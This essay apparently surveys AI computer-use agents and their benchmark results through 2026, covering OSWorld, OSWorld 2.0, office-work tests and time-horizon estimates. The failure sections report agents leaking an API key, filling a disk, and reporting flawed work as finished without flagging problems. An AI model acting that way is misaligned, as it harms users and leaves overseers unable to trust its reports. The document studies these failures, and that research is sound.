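The same project offers some support for Patel's idea that rebuilding applications would also improve coding. The Alibaba team had Qwen3.8-Max rebuild open-source programs, kept 35,000 of its best attempts and trained two other models to imitate them. Both models improved on three coding tests and two computer-use tests, by up to 17.9 percentage points. The team measured these gains from the first checkpoint it tested and didn't train comparison models on other work by Qwen3.8-Max, so part of the improvement may come from imitating a capable model, whatever the task.

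### Learned simulators

A developer could also train a model to imitate the software instead of programming a copy. The model would predict the next screen from the current screen and the agent's click.

Patel's example is EfficientZero, a system that learns to play Atari games by taking dozens of simulated steps for every step in the real game. Patel writes that after two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a person who had practised for the same time. Patel imagines future models doing something similar for each user's work, which the essay calls "dreaming". Patel considers this speculative because simulating the whole world is much harder than emulating a game such as Go.

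Office software would be hard for a learned simulator to reproduce. An Atari game is small and shows nearly everything on the screen, whereas an online shop has to keep a record of an order that the agent placed 50 screens ago. A simulator that only draws plausible pictures may lose track of the order, and it has no database for a checker to inspect. Patel's version of dreaming would be closer to CUA-Gym than to a system that predicts pictures, because the model writes its own practice environments.

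### What the early environments lacked

Replayable tasks have existed since MiniWoB in 2017, and realistic ones since WebArena in 2023. Agents still did badly on them for years, so something besides a lack of resettable websites must also have slowed progress.

A shortage of tasks is a more likely problem. WebArena and OSWorld have fewer than 1,200 tasks between them, and both were designed as tests, so a company that trained on them would have made its own scores meaningless. CUA-Gym tested the effect of task numbers by training the smaller model on about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, with the same starting model and settings. The largest set gave the best result, and performance was still rising when training ended. The two smaller sets levelled off closer to the starting score. CUA-Gym ran its largest experiments only once because of the cost, but the three runs ranked in the same order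 throughout training.

The variety of environments seems to matter less, although the evidence is weaker. Reinforcement learning was too expensive for this comparison, so the researchers trained models to imitate successful attempts by Claude. Spreading 3,000 attempts over 80 environments instead of 10 improved results modestly. Doubling the attempts to 6,000 across the same 80 environments improved them much more. The researchers conclude that more attempts can't replace variety, but they didn't test this by training a model on 6,000 attempts from 10 environments.

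None of these projects compared accurate and crude copies of the same website, so how much fidelity matters is mostly a matter of judgement. CUA-Gym's models gained only 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points on WebArena, although 94 of their 110 environments imitate web applications. The copies may have been too simple for the models to learn much about other websites. WebArena may also leave little room for improvement, since GPT-5.5 scores 68.9% there and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 65.6%, even though both do much better on OSWorld-Verified.

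A better starting model helps about as much as training on CUA-Gym. The larger Qwen model, which has about ten times as many weights as the smaller one, scored 62.2% on OSWorld-Verified before this training, almost exactly what the smaller one scored after it. The larger model then gained more from the training than the smaller one did, which suggests that the two kinds of improvement add up.

The models of 2024 were probably good enough to begin learning this way. GPT-4o completed 6.16% of OSWorld's office tasks when given both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. If it had that chance of succeeding on every task, about 40% of groups of eight attempts would include at least one success. Its successes were probably concentrated in the easiest tasks, so the share would be lower, but with 64 attempts per task and enough tasks, it would have had some successes to learn from.

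OpenAI's own models provide similar evidence. Kourabi and Patel report that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. Operator's model also used GPT-4o's vision. It completed 38.1% of OSWorld's tasks in January 2025, while GPT-4o itself completed 10.1% in ScaleCUA's tests with a limit of 50 steps. The score more than tripled without OpenAI pretraining a new model from scratch, although the two tests used different harnesses, and it is unclear how much of the gain came from copied websites and how much from demonstrations or general reasoning.

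## Computer use catches up on benchmarks, 2026

In the summer of 2025, the best agent completed about 61% of the tasks in the repaired version of OSWorld. A year later, Claude Fable 5 completed 86% using only screenshots, compared with 72.36% for people. By the end of 2026, the leading agents lost very few points on tests of ordinary office work, but they still failed more than half of the tasks in a set where most take a person over an hour.

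### The repaired OSWorld

The original OSWorld had so many faults that small score differences meant little. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent two months on some 300 reported problems, even though the lab had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release. The lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

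Bot detection had caused some of the problems. Google's search page and several shops blocked agents as bots, and a car rental site began using CAPTCHAs. The researchers sent some of this traffic through proxies or moved the task to a similar site, such as from the ticket seller SeatGeek to Ticketek.

Some checkers also marked correct work as wrong. In one task, the agent had to join two tables, but the instructions didn't specify what to do with the second header row, and the checker rejected some sensible answers. The researchers had classed another task as infeasible because they hadn't realised that an agent could do it by installing an extension. They mostly changed the checkers and left the instructions alone, to keep old and new scores roughly comparable.

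The repair doesn't seem to have made the test much easier. OpenAI had reported 38.1% for Operator's model on the original version in January 2025, and the same model scored about 31% on the repaired one. The two tests used different harnesses, so the drop is hard to interpret.

XLANG Lab also moved the test to Amazon's cloud, where it can run 50 copies at once and finish in minutes instead of more than ten hours. Developers who want an official score now have to let the lab run their agent.

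### Passing the human baseline

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces these official results. Yutori makes web agents, but the scores come from the benchmark's own team. None of the agents in this table received the accessibility tree:

| Date | Best result without coding tools | Best result with coding tools |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 56.0% | 60.8% |
| December 2025 | 67.1% | 72.6%, with ten attempts per task |
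| May 2026 | 80.4% | 83.6% |
| August 2026 | 86.0% | 90.2% |

When agents passed people depends on the rules. In December 2025, Agent S3 scored 72.6%, less than one task above the human baseline, by making ten attempts at each task and choosing one. With a single attempt, it scored 66.0%. An agent from Lenovo reached 74.5% in February 2026 with one attempt and coding tools. Future Humanism (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, scored 75%. In the official results, the first agents to pass the baseline without coding tools were Kimi K2.6 and Holo3, both in April.

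The developers' own figures are close to the official ones. According to R&D World (2026), Anthropic reported 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June, one point below the official result in August. Alibaba reported 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max the same month.

Changing the harness can still change a score by several points. Steel.dev, a vendor that tracks benchmark results, notes that Anthropic first reported 79.6% for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and later replaced this with 85.4% from a revised harness.

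Newer models also make better use of long attempts. Doubling the limit from 50 to 100 steps didn't help Claude Sonnet 4, but it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 58.1% to 62.9%. These are single runs, but the improvement is consistent with the newer model being better at noticing and correcting its mistakes.

The students who set the human baseline hadn't used the programs before, and a typical task took them two minutes. An agent that beats the baseline is better than a beginner at short tasks, but that is poor evidence of how well it would do an expert's full day of work.

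### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0*, published in June 2026, was meant to test something closer to that working day. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as tasks in the first OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the first OSWorld. Nearly two thirds of the tasks require more than one program or website.

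One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's policy, find the right amounts in a pile of receipts, and match them to emails and bank charges. The employee's details appear only in an earlier report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, and the agent is supposed to ask the user about this before submitting. (Another language model plays the user and knows only certain facts about the task.)

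Epoch AI's page on the benchmark defines two scores. The binary score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes per task. The two can differ widely. If a task has 27 checkpoints and an agent has an independent 95% chance of passing each one, its partial score will be 95%, but it will complete the task only about 25% of the time (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25).

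These were the main results in June, with a limit of 500 steps:

| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Cost per task | Tokens written per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | 224,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | 150,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | 37,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | 186,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 | 71,000 |

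Claude Opus 4.8 had completed about 83% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, but it completed 20.6% on the new test. Each attempt cost $72, or about $350 per successful task. That may be more than a person would charge for 1.6 hours of office work, and someone would still have to check which attempts had succeeded.

GPT-5.5 got about as far through the tasks as Opus 4.7 while writing a quarter as many tokens, but it completed fewer tasks. Allowing more steps helped GPT-5.5 only slightly. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists its partial score as 46.7% with 150 steps and 49.5% with either 300 or 500. Over the same range, Opus 4.7 rose from 20.3% to 49.1%. However, Opus could take only one action per step in those runs, while GPT-5.5 could take several, so the same step limit was stricter for Opus.

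Longer tasks were much harder to finish. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer task.

### Failures on long tasks

According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents carried out single actions such as clicks well, and usually failed because they lost track of the task as a whole. They forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check.

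An agent can fail a task this long before it reaches the difficult part, so the researchers examined attempts by three models and blamed a difficulty only if the agent had reached it and failed because of it. The agents were weakest when they had to work out facts missing from the instructions, keep track of many items, choose between conflicting records, or notice that something had changed.

The two leading models had different strengths. GPT-5.5 got a higher partial score on tasks that required visual precision, 51.2% against 43.9% for Opus 4.7. Opus did better on tasks where the agent should stop and ask the user, 52.0% against 43.1%, but there were only six such tasks.

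The models did little to fix mistakes; recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of each model's activity. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in their own agents in 2025.

Agents also did damage while working on tasks. One uploaded a project to GitLab with a secret API key still in it. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free disk space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk.

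### Newer scores on OSWorld 2.0

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task. The results table labels this a partial score, and the announcement includes no binary score. The result covers only tasks that work without internet access, and the 40 minutes come from a simulation of response times. The comparable results are 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes per task, and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5.

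Binary scores have risen too. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark, the best is 44.33% for Claude Opus 5, followed by 39.25% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The same leaderboard has a second entry for Opus 5 with the same settings and a score of 31.43%, and doesn't explain the difference. Other tests of Opus 5 add to the confusion:

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Partial score | Binary score |
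|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at the model's release | 70.6% | – |
| Anthropic, in a September comparison | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| OpenAI, offline tasks only | 70.2% | – |
| Snorkel AI, lower entry | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Snorkel AI, higher entry | 77.7% | 44.3% |

Steel.dev suggests that such scores vary because the June and August versions of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading, and because developers use different grader models and different subsets of tasks. A gap of two or three points between models from different companies is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

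Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest partial score, 77.9%. Vellum gives its binary score as 41.7%, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for this run. Still, every binary score in the table is well above the 20.6% that Opus 4.8 reached in June, so agents almost certainly improved during the summer.

The work has also become cheaper. Simular, which helped create the benchmark, reports a binary score of 28.25% for its agent Sai at $15.70 per attempted task. That comes to about $56 per completed task, roughly a sixth of the cost with Opus 4.8.

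### Office work in the browser

Shorter office tasks have become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. In *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the research company Artificial Analysis explains why it tried and failed to build a benchmark of such tasks.

The test has 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent gets a short brief and some files, and must edit and save the files using screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. It receives no accessibility tree and can't open the files directly. Reading the page's source code wouldn't help much, because Microsoft's web programs draw much of their interface as a picture. When the agent finishes, a program that uses no AI model checks the saved files item by item.

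GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. These scores are averages that include partial credit, so they resemble the partial score on OSWorld 2.0 more than the binary one. Most of the lost points came from two tasks that required the agent to follow a drawn line. On the other 50, Opus 5.5 scored 100% and Astra 99.9%. The researchers tried several ways to make the tasks harder, but found no fair version that separated the top models by how well they used the browser.

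In 2024, models completed well under a tenth of OSWorld's office tasks, and inaccurate clicks were the most common problem. By contrast, five of the models Artificial Analysis tested, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. The main remaining problem was misreading, such as taking a wrong value from the screen, which caused between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models whose errors the researchers examined.

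The agents were much worse at detecting their own mistakes. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no problem. Running the task again doesn't reliably fix the mistakes, because for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong every time.

An accountant can use software that is wrong 2% of the time if it marks the doubtful cells, but if it reports everything as finished, someone has to check every cell. Su argued in 2025 that many practical uses need a success rate of at least 95%. The best agents now exceed that on this test, but their reports still do a poor job of showing which work needs checking.

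### Code as a way round the screen

Agents may have improved all these scores by avoiding the screen, since many tasks that look like computer use can be done with a script. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 used code, APIs and files for 78% of its activity. Opus 4.7 divided its work more evenly, with about 37% for code and files and 37% for the graphical interface. OSWorld 2.0 reports that GPT-5.5's approach worked well when the data had a clear structure, and less well when an important condition appeared only on the screen.

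However, code explains little of the rise on OSWorld-Verified. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the best results with and without coding tools both rose by 30 points, and the gap between them went from about five points to four. The separation isn't perfect, because an agent without special coding tools can still open a terminal on the desktop and type commands, as some did in 2024. The office test rules this out more firmly, since the agents had only a browser.

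Code is still the better choice where it is available. Artificial Analysis gave the same briefs and files to agents that could run code but had no browser. The top models scored two to three points higher, and the cost per attempt fell from $0.17 to $0.087 for Terra and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Opus. On a separate set of 25 long banking tasks, code was about 80% cheaper for Terra and 90% cheaper for a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna.

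Aggarwal and Welleck had found a much larger penalty for working through the screen in VSCode, where extra tools more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4's score. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but for office work the main penalty now seems to be higher cost.

Long tasks are also hard for agents that can use code. Agents' Last Exam tests professional work and lets agents use commands, files and APIs as well as the screen. Graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks, but the best pass rate on its latest version is 47.5%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents may therefore struggle with OSWorld 2.0 mostly because they struggle with long, messy work of any kind.

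### Computer use and software time horizons

METR estimated in a 2025 study that computer use was about two years behind coding and mathematics. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which were mostly software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. By the November 2026 report, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

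Applying METR's 2025 formula to the OSWorld scores gives a rough idea of where computer use stands. With β at 0.6 and every task treated as if it took the median time, the results are:

| Agent | Test and score | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | OSWorld, 38.1% | 1.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mid-2026 | OSWorld-Verified, 83.4% | 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mid-2026 | OSWorld 2.0, 20.6% binary | 20 minutes |
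| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, 31.4% or 44.3% binary | 39 or 74 minutes |

The two estimates for Opus 4.8 are surprisingly close, given that one comes from two-minute tasks and the other from tasks of an hour and a half. This makes the method somewhat more believable here, though the agreement could be luck. A horizon estimated from a score near 50% also depends less on the assumed value of β. For the 44.3% result, halving β gives a horizon of about 57 minutes and doubling it gives about 84.

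On these figures, the time horizon for computer use rose from 1.5 minutes to between 39 and 74 minutes in about 18 months, doubling every three to four months. That is about the same rate as for software, but the best software horizon is still 22 to 42 times longer, a gap of about 16 to 19 months at METR's current doubling time.

So computer use may have narrowed its gap with software by a few months since 2025, or not at all, because the error in this calculation is easily that large. OSWorld 2.0 is also scored more strictly than many of METR's tasks, since it fails an agent for missing one checkpoint out of 27. The numbers don't support the idea that computer use has been improving much more slowly than software. As in METR's original study, computer use seems to have started later and then improved at a normal rate.

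### The 2025 forecasts

Epoch AI predicted that the best OSWorld score would exceed 85% by the end of 2025. The best score at that point was 72.6%, and reaching it took ten attempts per task. Models reached 85% around June 2026, so the forecast was about half a year early.

Douglas expected agents to be able to apply three effects in a row in Photoshop by May 2026. That is a short task, and judging by the OSWorld-Verified results from April and May, the best agents could probably have done it. It is harder to say whether flight booking was a "solved problem" by then, because a travel site can block even a skilled agent.

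Douglas's confident forecast about expense reports is roughly half right. An agent that scores 98% on office tasks can surely fill in a simple claim with clean receipts. But the expense claim in OSWorld 2.0, which has missing details and an email that arrives halfway through, better represents what makes people hate expense reports, and the best agents finish fewer than half of that benchmark's tasks.

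Patel had bet against agents doing someone's taxes from start to finish by the end of 2026. The evidence is indirect but mostly supports that bet. In June no model finished a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, although newer models may have done so since. MBABench 2.0, which tests building financial models in spreadsheets, is closer to tax work than most benchmarks, and the best pass rate on it is 15.8%. Patel also gave even odds that agents would be able to do a small business's taxes by 2028, and that forecast is still open.

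Patel's argument that longer tasks would slow progress has held up better than his other reasons for doubt. Agents do fail mostly on long tasks, but if the estimated horizons are even roughly right, this hasn't yet slowed their improvement.

### What changed before the scores rose

The shortage of data on where things are on the screen eased first. Models for locating buttons were already improving quickly in early 2025, and combining them with a reasoning model made a large difference. In the official July 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of OSWorld-Verified's tasks by itself and 51.0% with Jedi-7B, a small model trained to find the right spot to click.

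Better reasoning, which Patel doesn't list, also mattered. XLANG Lab put GPT-4o at about 5% on the repaired test, while o3 reached 23.0%. OpenAI reportedly built o3 on the same pretrained model, so the gain came from later training, much of which had nothing to do with operating software. XLANG Lab therefore expected general improvements in models to carry over to computer use.

At the same time, the lab attributed the success of the leading models in 2025 mainly to large collections of human demonstrations. These explanations are compatible because the agents that scored highest that summer combined a reasoning model with other parts, while the demonstrations were used to train models that did everything themselves. OpenAI is less specific about GPT-6 Astra. It credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and says it trained the model for professional environments.

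Practice environments became much more common in the same period, with more than 35 suppliers in business by January 2026. The best score without coding tools rose from 56% to 80% between August 2025 and April 2026. The timing is consistent with practice in these environments raising scores, but the companies don't publish how much of the improvement came from it.

Larger context windows also arrived, but agents didn't need them to pass the human baseline. The official runs that passed it were limited to 100 steps, and 100 screenshots at 1,500 tokens each fit in a 200,000-token window. Context matters more on OSWorld 2.0. According to Steel.dev, Google ran Gemini 4 Argon with compaction, which summarises earlier steps. OpenAI lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier context in Codex.

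By the time scores rose, researchers had removed much of the bot detection from the tests, though it hadn't eased on the web itself. They used proxies and substitute websites in OSWorld-Verified and built 31 web services for OSWorld 2.0, partly so that nobody would block the agents.
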